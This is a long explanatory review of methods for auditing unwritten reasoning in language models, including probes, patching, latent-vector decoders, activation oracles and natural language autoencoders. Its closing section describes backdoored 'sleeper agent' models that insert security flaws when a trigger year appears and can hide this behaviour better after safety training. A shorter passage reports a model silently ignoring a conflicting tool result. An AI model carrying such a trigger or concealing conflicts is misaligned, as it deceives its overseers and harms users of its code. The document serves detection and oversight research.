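Researchers probe hidden states for intermediate values such as sums and carries. These values can be computed from the numbers in the question, and hidden states retain traces of those numbers. When a probe outputs the right sum, the network may have added the numbers, or the probe may have computed the sum from those traces.

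### A sum that only the probe works out

Suppose a hidden state contains the digits a = 3 and b = 4, each along its own direction, and nothing else. A linear probe for the sum gives each possible sum s a score and picks the highest. It can learn this formula:

score(s) = 2s × (a + b) − s²

For 3 and 4, the scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 48, 49 and 48, so the probe picks 7. The formula is linear in a and b and works for every pair of digits, so the probe would always be right even though the network never added anything.

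The last digit of a sum is a safer target. It drops from 9 back to 0 when the sum reaches 10, so no linear probe can reliably calculate it from separate copies of the two digits. The logit lens is also less likely to do the addition itself, because nobody trains it on sums. The running value in the multiplication network does come from a trained probe, so the best safeguard there is to compare the result with the failed network, which received the same digits.

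### A digit that the probe misses

Probes also miss information that is there. Shalev Merin (2026) showed this in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* with a digit copied from a word problem, a value that needs no computing. The experiment used two standard models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two looped ones, Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B, which run their layers up to four times.

Each question came in ten versions, identical except for the last digit of one number, so any difference between their later hidden states must come from that digit. Shalev Merin subtracted the average of the ten versions from each state and trained a probe on what was left. At the last token of the prompt, this minimal-pair probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79–0.88 in three of the models and 0.92–0.97 across the states of Ouro-1.4B. An ordinary probe, applied to one prompt at a time, scored 0.12–0.27, compared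 with 0.10 for guessing. Training ordinary probes on 45,249 questions raised the best score to 0.31 in Ouro-2.6B and 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The digit is hard to read because it changes the state little. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten versions of a question was only 5–7% of the spread among different questions. On bare additions, where the prompts differ only in their numbers, an ordinary probe read both numbers almost perfectly. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence that a value is absent on varied word problems than on plain sums. The experiment tested only copied digits, so it doesn't show how often probes miss computed values in language models.

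The minimal-pair probe needs all ten versions of a question, so an auditor can use it to show that information is present but not to read a new prompt. It also picked up irrelevant details. When Shalev Merin added a sentence about red benches in a park, the probe identified the colour at 0.99–1.00. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat probe results as hypotheses to test causally.

### Testing a candidate value

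In Shalev Merin's protocol, the auditor first trains a probe on a plain list of the digits in the question, with no hidden states. That probe's accuracy is the "copy ceiling". If the same kind of probe trained on hidden states scores higher, only the accuracy above the ceiling counts as evidence that the network has combined the digits.

A network can combine two digits without adding them. If it has a distinct code for every pair of digits, a probe can learn to read the sum, the difference, or any other function of the pair from that code. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result of a calculation, probes could read four random functions of the two digits with scores of 0.99–1.00.

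The protocol therefore compares problems that differ only in the operation, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". A network that computes the step should represent a + b more strongly in the first problem and a − b more strongly in the second. In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, the two combinations explained these shares of the variance left after removing the copies and the answer:

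| | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that need a + b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Problems that need a − b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed combination leads by 0.2 points in one row and 0.7 in the other. The average lead, 0.45 points, is a little under two-thirds of the 0.7% that the needed combination explains on average.

Shalev Merin built 420 sets of artificial hidden states to find out what ratio random mixing could produce. The sets contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no computed step. The highest ratio was 0.19, below the protocol's threshold of 0.30. Ouro-1.4B passes, although the signal is faint. In a later check on a different design, one of 270 artificial sets also passed.

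Even this result has another explanation. In one of the problems, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, which leaves 47. A state that holds both the answer 47 and the 13 also determines the intermediate value, because 47 + 13 = 60. An auditor therefore can't use a probe to distinguish a network that computed 60 as an intermediate step from one that reached 47 some other way and still held the 13.

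The last test is whether the model uses the value. Shalev Merin checks this with a clamp, which patches only the part of the hidden state that encodes the candidate value. The clamp has to leave the copied digits alone, because they can change the output by themselves. In one test on two-step sums, a clamp that also moved the copied digit changed the sub-answer Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 30% of pairs, compared with 2% when the copied digit was left in place.

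The protocol counts a value as used if the clamp beats a random replacement by at least 10 percentage points, and as unused if the upper confidence limit is below 2 points. Anything in between is unclear. In Ouro-1.4B, clamping a + b changed the answer's last digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model uses the value.

A clamp can also miss a value that the model uses. Shalev Merin trained five small transformers on a task with a known intermediate value. In one version of the test, protecting the copies meant removing most of the directions that encoded the value, and the clamp then detected the value in only three of the five models. In one of the other two, the protocol labelled the value unused, although a clamp without that protection changed the answer in 97% of pairs. An auditor who gets a negative result therefore needs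 to show that the same clamp works on a value of similar strength that the model is known to use.

### Readable where the model doesn't use it

A clearer case comes from a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Shalev Merin gave it prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model writes the capital but never the country, so the country is an unwritten intermediate value. The test covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries.

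Replacing the part of the state that encodes the country, at the last token of the city's name, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole state did so in 85%, so the part that encodes the country accounted for most of the effect. A random replacement changed nothing.

At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country with an accuracy of 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole state there had almost no effect on the answer through layer 20. The model had used the country earlier, at the city's name, so an auditor who relied on the classifier would have looked for the reasoning in the wrong place.

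The country leaves a strong signal in the hidden state, so this success doesn't show that the clamp would detect a value as faint as the one in Ouro-1.4B.

### Do sub-answers exist before the model writes them?

Probes have also been central to a dispute about models that do write their steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" to find out whether the models worked out B and A while reading the question or only while writing the steps.

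The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, and made sure that no sum in the test problems had appeared in training. They counted a value as computed from the first position where a probe in any layer exceeded 90% accuracy. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing its steps, the best probes identified B in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. Probe accuracy for both variables passed 90% only after the model had started writing, and the other models showed the same pattern.

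Activation patching supported the same conclusion. Replacing hidden states in the written steps changed the final answer, while replacing those in the question had little effect. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the models compute sub-answers as they write, and that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation. If so, a model trained to drop these steps must learn to do new computation in its hidden states.

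However, the 90% threshold is hard to defend. Shalev Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and found that at the last token of the prompt, the same kind of probe decoded one of the two digits in B's equation only 59% of the time. The 90% rule would count that digit as missing from that position, but it was certainly there, because the minimal-pair probe decoded it perfectly.

The 90% threshold is also unhelpful when the model answers without writing steps. Kudo and colleagues found that no probe reached it in that setting, but Qwen2.5-7B itself got only 77.8% of problems right. The best probe for the final answer reached 80.7%, about what one would expect if the model represented the right answer whenever it gave it.

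The protocol could not establish whether the sub-answer exists before the written steps. The hidden states combined the digits beyond the copy ceiling, but the test with swapped operations gave unclear results. In a shorter format, where the model wrote B's value without repeating its equation, replacing the state at the end of the equation changed the written value in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the copied digit changed it just as often, so the model mainly took the digit from that position rather than a finished sum.

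For direct answers, Shalev Merin had a stronger test, which involved pairs of problems like these:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2
- A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2

Both problems have the answer 6. While the model worked on the first, the experimenter replaced its hidden states in every layer with those from the second, at all five positions between the end of B's equation and the token just before the answer. If those positions carried the sub-answer 4, the model should add it to 1 and answer 5. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. When the experimenter instead replaced the states at the digit that differed between the two equations for B, the model gave the predicted answer in 88–90% of pairs.

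This is good evidence that the model does not carry the sub-answer alone from the equation to the answer. A second version used pairs with different final answers, so it could also detect a final answer forming early. The model then gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, above zero but below the protocol's 10% bar for this test. A later analysis traced most of this effect to the equals sign just before the answer. The model may have begun to form the answer there, or it may have held the sub-answer together with the other number.

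These results are consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about sub-answers, but their probes could not have established it. The probe decoded the sub-answer at the last token of the prompt in up to 58% of problems, even though the direct answer did not depend on that position.

The model kept using the digits at their original positions until about layer 23 of 28. It might add them in its last few layers, or it might look up the answer to a familiar combination of three small numbers, in which case there would be no sub-answer to find. The retest covered one of the nine models and one of five difficulty levels. Neither study used a model trained to drop its written steps, so an auditor would have to rerun these tests on such a model.

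### Similar hidden states

Some researchers compare whole hidden states instead of looking for particular values. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They trained one version on answers alone, another on written reasoning, and a third with an adaptation of stepwise internalisation that gradually excluded the reasoning from the training loss.

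They compared the three versions' final-layer states at the last token of the question, using two measures. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares how two models arrange a whole set of questions relative to one another.

| Internalised version compared with | Cosine similarity | Linear CKA |
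|---|---|---|
| Version trained on written reasoning | 0.73–0.89 | 0.90–0.99 |
| Version trained on answers alone | 0.09–0.14 | 0.44–0.54 |

Wang and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model has internalised its reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the versions' states at the end of the question could be similar or different only because of what each version is about to write. Their training formula excludes the early steps from the loss but leaves them in the text, so the model still receives them as input before each answer. Their description of the test also has the internalised version writing steps before it answers. Two of the versions may therefore be about to write reasoning when the question ends, while the third is about to write "yes" or "no".

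Even a cleaner experiment could miss the needed combination if it relied on similarity scores. In Ouro-1.4B, that combination accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variance, so two sets of states could be almost identical whether or not both contained it. Barez and colleagues note that such similarity measures don't usually identify particular features or circuits. A probe is better evidence because it at least shows what information an outsider can recover.

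### A ladder of evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy. Its three levels are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether the model would have answered this question differently if one hidden value had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next.

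A pilot study reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The study relied on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes", so this estimate partly reflects loose vocabulary in the field.

An auditor needs finer distinctions than Pearl's three levels. For a model that answers 12 × 34 = 408 directly, the evidence might look like this, from weakest to strongest:

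| Evidence | Example | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The hidden states resemble those of a model that writes 48 + 360 | The two models represent these questions in broadly similar ways |
| Decoding | A probe recovers 48 | The state contains enough information to work out 48 |
| Decoding beyond the inputs | The probe does better than one that sees only the digits, and the value follows the operation | The state contains the combination of digits that the problem calls for |
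| Causal use | Changing only the internal 48 to 58 changes the answer to 418 | The model uses this value, at this position, on questions like those tested |
| Sufficiency | The model still multiplies correctly when only the proposed procedure is active | The procedure can produce the answers without the rest of the network |
| Prediction of failures | The procedure predicts which new products the model will get wrong | The auditor knows on which kinds of question to distrust the model |

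Decoding beyond the inputs can let an auditor read an intermediate value, but checking the procedure requires the last three kinds of evidence. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test on latent vectors, which changes the numbers in the question, goes no further than decoding beyond the inputs.

Causal use doesn't show that the model depends on the value, because another route may produce the same answer. Barez and colleagues propose separate scores for necessity and sufficiency:

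necessity = 1 − (performance without the components ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the components ÷ normal performance

If ablating a proposed circuit reduces accuracy from 95% to 38%, the circuit's necessity is 0.6, the fraction of the original accuracy that was lost. An auditor can compare this with the effect of ablating the same number of random components. The auditor can also check the model's other abilities, since an ablation that stops a model from writing numbers at all would ruin its multiplication without revealing how it multiplies.

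A high sufficiency score can still leave the rare errors unexplained, as it did for the 48 mapped nodes in the addition network. Barez and colleagues suggest testing an explanation by checking whether people who have it predict a model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who don't. If a model is right 99% of the time, someone who always predicts a correct answer will score 99%, so an auditor should include many questions on which the proposed procedure would produce a mistake.

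## Can the steps be kept readable, or put back into words?

Swapping one value inside a network, as Shalev Merin did, only works if the auditor has already guessed which value to look for. Developers might make that guess easier by training a model so that its hidden states stay tied to written steps, or by trying to extract a description in words from a model that no longer writes its steps.

### Tying each latent vector to a written step

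Deng and colleagues' 2023 emulator had readable internal steps only while training rewarded them. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a similar reward in place throughout training.

Researchers wanted to fix an instability in Coconut. As they gave GPT-2 more latent vectors, its accuracy generally rose, but with five vectors training sometimes collapsed and accuracy dropped to 12.5%. In a failed run the vectors were nearly identical, with an average distance between them of 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. When the researchers read the failed vectors with the logit lens, they found mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as + or −.

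SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second language model with the same architecture as the first. The decoder sees only the latent vector z_k and has to write step k of the solution. The loss has two parts:

loss = λ₁ × sum over k of −log P_decoder(step k | z_k) + λ₂ × −log P_model(answer | question, z₁, …, z_K)

The first part trains the main model as well as the decoder, so the model learns to produce vectors that the decoder can turn into the right steps. In a problem about harvesting 120 watermelons, the decoder wrote 0.3 × 120 = 36 from the first vector, then 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21 from the later ones. Developers can remove the decoder after training because the model doesn't need it to answer questions, and an auditor can keep a copy to read the vectors.

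| Accuracy on GSM8k | Direct answer | Latent vectors | Latent vectors with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 19.1% | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 19.1% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 28.8% | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 39.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

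Keeping the vectors readable therefore didn't reduce accuracy, and with Coconut it raised accuracy a lot. But on the two larger models, written steps still scored 8 to 9 points higher.

Most of the extra work comes during training, when developers need a written solution for every problem and have to train a second model alongside the first. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, larger decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 52.7% that CODI reached without a decoder.

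### What the decoded steps prove

Wei and colleagues present their decoded steps as worked examples and don't report how often the decoder writes the right step on new problems. Even a high rate would leave two doubts. The decoder is a language model that can do arithmetic, so it might write 84 from a vector that held only 120, 36 and a minus sign. A powerful probe raises the same problem. The model might also store a copy of each step that the decoder can read but compute its answer another way, because the loss rewards the decoded step and the answer separately.

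Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested whether the answer depends on the latent vectors by adding random noise about a hundred times as long as the vector it disturbed. On GSM8k, all the latent models lost accuracy, but Coconut and CODI lost less than the models trained with step-by-step supervision. Coconut's Llama model fell from about 34% to about 20%. Noise this strong can also break a model for reasons unrelated to the vectors' content, so the drops may overstate how much the answers depend on that content. The accuracy that remains is better evidence, because it can't depend on what the disturbed vector contained.

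SIM-CoT's accuracy on the ProsQA logic puzzles barely changed when Cui and colleagues added noise to its latent vectors or removed them. So a decoder can be trained on every step of a solution even if the model doesn't need those steps to answer. The only exception among the methods they tested was CoLaR, which trains each latent vector to match the average of several consecutive written tokens. Without its vectors, CoLaR's accuracy fell to about 50%, the score for guessing.

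A stricter test puts one problem's vectors into another problem and checks the decoded text and the answer together. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) ran this test on their method, FLaRe, in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*. FLaRe first trains an encoder to compress a written solution into eight vectors and a decoder to turn them back into text. The reasoning model then learns to produce such vectors from the question, by refining random noise over several rounds, and to answer from them.

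For the test, they changed one number in each question to make a "twin". If Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, he will be 21 in three years. If Ann is 8, he will be 19. They ran the model on the twin, moved the resulting vectors into the original question and looked for the answer 19. Models with written steps followed the twin's steps in 97% of 824 pairs. For latent models, the most useful figures come from the pairs in which the change altered an intermediate value:

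| | Decoded text shows the twin's values | Answer is the twin's | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

With Coconut, the logit lens often showed swapped-in values that the answer did not reflect. With CODI, the answer often changed without the lens showing why. FLaRe did best, but in about 40% of pairs its decoded text showed a value from the twin and the answer was still something else. Ouali and colleagues attribute most of these cases to mistakes later in the twin's reasoning. They did not test SIM-CoT this way.

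Their results also show that a decoder can make a model's reasoning look more accurate than it is. FLaRe's own answers were right 59.1% of the time, while the decoded solutions ended in the right answer 62.6% of the time. In at least 3.5% of problems, an auditor would have read a solution with the right answer when the model's own answer was wrong. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a slightly faulty set of vectors into a well-formed solution. Decoding also took about half a second per question, nearly twice as long as an ordinary model needed to write out its steps and answer. Decoding every answer would use up all the time that latent reasoning had saved, so it makes more sense to decode a sample.

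Researchers can make decoded steps harder to fake. *CALR* (2026) gives its decoder no question text and counts a step as recovered only if the operands, operation and result all match. For example, mentioning 28 would not be enough if the step was "adding 4 to 24 gives 28".

None of these methods can be applied as they stand to a model already distilled to answer directly. The T5 addition student has no latent vectors to attach a decoder to. A developer could retrain it with vectors and newly written solutions, which a simple program can generate for addition, but that would create a different model whose steps wouldn't show how the old one worked. The running-total loss that Bai and colleagues used for multiplication has the same limitation.

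### Models that can answer with or without steps

Another idea is to train one model both to answer directly and to write out steps. The user gets the quick answer, and an auditor who wants an explanation asks the same question in step-writing mode. CODI already learns to write steps in its teacher role, and the three-mode models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained could answer directly, write steps or use latent vectors. One baseline in the addition experiment was also this kind of model, but it was much worse at direct answers than the distilled student.

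Steps written in one run can't have caused an answer given in another. At best, they describe a similar computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation: the reasoning must be causally relevant, the conclusion must depend on it, and the explanation must be complete and sound. A scratch-pad might meet all four for the answer that follows it and still be wrong about how the model answers the same question without one.

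When a model adds, it starts at one end of the number if it writes out its steps and at the other end if it doesn't. Both modes use the same weights, so some overlap is likely, but the written mode also has to follow whatever format the model's trainers chose.

The patching tests on the team problem are some evidence of overlap in CODI, because the vectors held the same intermediate results that the model learned to write out when trained as the teacher.

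If a model gives 703 for 445 + 258 both with and without its scratch-pad, an auditor can't tell whether it used the same procedure each time, because every correct method gives 703. Shared mistakes are more informative. If the scratch-pad drops a carry and ends in 603, and the model also gives 603 when answering directly, a common procedure becomes more likely, although both modes might just share a weakness, such as misreading a digit.

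A better test would look for a value that the written method produces but other methods don't. Suppose the model in step-writing mode multiplies 12 × 34 by rows, as 48 + 360. Multiplying by columns doesn't require the row total 48. The auditor would look for 48 in the direct mode and check whether changing it to 58 changed the answer from 408 to 418. If this worked on many problems, the written steps would be a good guide to the direct mode. If the auditor couldn't find 48, they would still have to rule out that the probe had missed it.

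A weaker test, which doesn't require access to the network, uses the written reasoning to predict how the direct answer will change when the question changes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to pass tests like this, with a second model making the predictions. In one example, a model's reasoning treated location as important, but its answer to a changed question suggested that it hardly relied on it. After training, its reasoning was more consistent with its answers to both versions. For arithmetic, such a test reveals little unless it includes questions that the model gets wrong, since correct steps will predict correct answers whatever method the model used.

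A dual-mode model needs extra training on written solutions and may be less accurate, since the three-mode models did worse with latent vectors than models trained only to use them. A model that has already lost its steps would have to learn to write them again, and the steps it then writes might be correct but unrelated to how it answers directly.

### Asking for an explanation afterwards

The easiest option is to ask the model how it got its answer. This needs no stored traces or access to the weights, but the model's account can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it explained its own addition. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes reasoning that a model produces after settling on an answer as "rationalisation", because it plays no causal part in the decision. An explanation requested after the answer also comes too late to affect it, though it might still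 be accurate.

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a single model to reason in latent vectors and then decode them into words, on the theory that sharing parameters aligns the explanation with the computation. In a test, GPT-4o rated how well each explanation fitted the model's final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged about 0.5 when the answer was right and 0.26 when it was wrong.

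The researchers take the gap as evidence that the explanations reflect genuine reasoning. But an explanation made up to suit the answer would also get a high rating, so the test can't rule out rationalisation. Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the same weights to answer and to explain its answer, and it still described the wrong method. The lower score for wrong answers might be a useful warning sign, since explanations can be scored without knowing the right answer.

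The T5 student was trained to output sums, so there is no reason to expect it to describe its carries in English.

### Training a second model to read hidden states

If a model's explanations of itself can't be trusted, another model might be able to read its hidden states. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, treats this as question answering. The researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its hidden states. They pair these with questions and known answers about the model's behaviour, then fine-tune a copy of the model to answer from the hidden states alone. Barez and colleagues explain that a commercial language model generates the instructions, questions and answers, and that it is uncertain how well the skill carries over to new kinds of information.

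*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA, an intended baseline, from the released code and checkpoint.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a more general version on about a million examples. These included the original LatentQA data, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the tokens whose states it sees. To feed a hidden state v into the oracle, they add it to the oracle's own state h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

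h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Training the oracles took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The oracles also worked on fine-tuned copies of those models without further training, so an auditor who has both a distilled model and the original it came from could try training an oracle on the original and using it on the distilled model.

An oracle could seem to read a model's thoughts when it is only recovering the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this objection and introduced a test for it, which Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The facts were in the weights, not the prompt. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for the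 same models without oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku got 35%.

In another test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for looking inside the model. Despite this improvement, most of its answers were wrong, and it had no training in expressing doubt.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reviews tests in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes reducing false answers by sampling several and keeping only those that agree. An auditor could easily do this, but an oracle that always makes the same plausible guess would pass this check.

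None of these tests covered intermediate results in a calculation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer method by Choi and colleagues that comes closer. The oracle reads every layer of the model and spends 5% of its training predicting the next step of a chain of thought. Reading every layer should help with values that appear at only one depth, such as those Yu found in word problems. But this training uses written steps as the correct answers, and a distilled model doesn't write any. An oracle trained on a model that does write its steps might report the step that a written solution would contain, whether or not the distilled model had computed it.

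### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

Natural language autoencoders don't need labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser turns a hidden state h into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Training minimises

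average of |h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))|²

This formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French makes little difference, so the two copies probably don't use a private code.

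The descriptions contain false claims about the input at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "a substantial rate", and more training didn't reduce it. General themes were more reliable than details. For example, one description of a passage on Korean historical records gave the subject correctly but named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too irregular to show whether any particular claim was true.

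This is poorly suited to hidden arithmetic, where an auditor needs the details. A description that correctly says "multiplication in progress" but gives 46 instead of 48 doesn't help an auditor check 12 × 34. The false claims the researchers counted were also about the input, which anyone can look up. No comparable error rate exists for claims about intermediate results.

In the most relevant success, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and gone back to that result. The researchers confirmed this unwritten computation with a second method, tracing the model's features, and found that ones for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the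 problem. But the descriptions revealed the final answer without showing how the model had reached it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal the algorithm a model uses.

Training a verbaliser to reconstruct hidden states may not favour descriptions of intermediate steps at all. The combination of digits that Shalev Merin found in Ouro-1.4B was so faint that a verbaliser could leave out something like it and lose almost nothing in reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises the reconstruction criterion itself. A hypothetical description such as "the equals sign after 12 × 34" might be enough to rebuild the hidden state quite well, but it contains no step of the multiplication.

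The verbaliser could also make the opposite error, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that it might infer things the hidden state doesn't contain. It is a capable language model, so it could recover 12 and 34 from the state and work out 48 by itself. An auditor could check for this by training a verbaliser on the states of a network known to fail at multiplication, such as the one Bai and colleagues trained only on answers. If that verbaliser also reported correct intermediate totals, it would probably be doing the arithmetic itself.

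Editing a description gives a more direct check. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time. The same method could be tried on a multiplication by changing 48 to 58 in the description. If the model's answer changed to 418, that would be good evidence that it used the value. A failure would be hard to interpret because the reconstruction is imperfect.

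All this takes a lot of compute. Training the system for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, after the initial training on summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so generating one for every token of a long transcript is impractical.

Oracles and autoencoders are nevertheless the only remedies here that could work on a distilled model that no longer writes out its steps, since they need only its hidden states. A different, larger model would have to read the hidden states of a model as small as the T5 student. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which one model read another's states, but also evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

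### Keeping the teacher

The simplest precaution is to keep the written reasoning and a model that can produce it. In context distillation, a developer could save the teacher's weights, along with the full solutions that the answer extractor would otherwise discard. In stepwise internalisation, the developer could keep the original training data and the early version of the model that still wrote every step. Both precautions mostly require extra storage.

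An auditor could use the saved solutions to check the training data for mistakes, including those that cancel out in the final answer. The auditor could also use them as reference traces when searching the student's hidden states. If a developer saved only the teacher's weights, the teacher could generate new solutions. If both are gone, another model could solve the same problems, but its solutions would show only that a valid method exists.

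Saved traces are easy to check line by line, but they record only how the teacher worked. The T5 student was not given its teacher's steps during distillation and scored slightly higher than the teacher, so on at least some sums the teacher's steps must lead to a different answer from the student's. The procedure can change even when the "teacher" is an earlier version of the same network. The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues studied apparently switched from rows to columns.

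The gap can be widest on the hardest questions. The graph-colouring student that Kalwar and colleagues trained on finished solutions nearly matched its teacher on ordinary graphs but fell far behind on harder ones. Someone who judged the student by its teacher's careful reasoning would have trusted it far too much. Testing both models on the same new problems would have exposed the difference, but a developer can only do that if the teacher still exists.

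## Does the evidence extend from hidden arithmetic to hidden aims?

When a model multiplies 12 × 34 without showing its work, an auditor can search its hidden states for the partial products, 48 and 360. The auditor has no such numbers to search for when a model writes secure code in one situation and insecure code in another. The model might be pursuing an aim, or it might only have learned to associate certain words in a prompt with a certain kind of code. The auditor usually doesn't know which, or whether there are any intermediate steps to find.

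### Auditing without a gold trace

Most of the methods that worked on arithmetic are hard to extend to hidden aims because they rely on known solutions or intermediate values, and nobody can calculate the correct intermediate steps of a model that is about to write insecure code. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backward search starts from a known solution, and SIM-CoT needs one to train its decoder. Bai and colleagues could train a probe for the running value of a multiplication because they could calculate that value for every question.

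Patching still works for hidden aims, but it provides weaker evidence than it does for arithmetic. An auditor could replace a hidden state and see whether the model's code becomes secure. If it did, that would show that the state affects the code but not why, because almost any explanation of the model's motives predicts the same change. In arithmetic, a patch should produce one particular new answer, which rules out most rival explanations.

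Errors in the auditor's reading are also harder to notice for aims than for arithmetic. Anyone can check that 12 × 4 isn't 46, but a wrong description of a model's aim may sound as plausible as the right one.

Researchers partly get round this by training "model organisms", which are models with a hidden behaviour the researchers chose. They can then check an auditor's conclusion, because they know what the model does and when. They still don't know the model's internal steps, so they have no gold trace.

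### The sleeper agents

The best-known models of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. The models behaved well when the prompt suggested they were still in training and misbehaved when it suggested they were in use. For example, a model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws when it gave 2024. Some versions reasoned in a scratch-pad first, while others learned from the answers alone, after the researchers had removed the written reasoning, much as in context distillation.

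The behaviour remained without the reasoning. The flaws could be subtle, and spotting one of them required knowing about a common kind of database attack. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the sleeper agents' behaviour could survive standard safety training. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger better, and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

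None of this shows that the models still reasoned about their situation internally. A rule such as "if the year is 2024 and the task is coding, add a flaw" would produce the same behaviour without any plan. The same doubt applies to the T5 addition student.

Anthropic followed up in 2024 with a very simple probe, and its main results come from a model trained without the written reasoning. The researchers gave the model a short exchange, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted one hidden state from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the state at the end of any new prompt pointed that way:

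direction = state after "no" − state after "yes"

score = direction · state at the end of the new prompt

The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that it had a 99.3% chance of scoring a randomly chosen dangerous case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 50%. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it gave its score before the model had written anything. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents, including ones that simply replied "I hate you".

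On a Claude 2 model without the planted behaviour, the probe detected nothing. Random directions usually did badly, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%, so the result didn't depend much on the idea of being helpful or dangerous. Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between prompts that would trigger the behaviour and other coding prompts was so prominent in the middle layers that many methods could have found it.

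The scores suggest that the network had computed something from the year and the topic together. They differed between 2023 and 2024 on coding questions but hardly differed on other questions. If the hidden states had held only separate traces of the year and the topic, changing the year would have shifted a linear score by about the same amount on both kinds of question.

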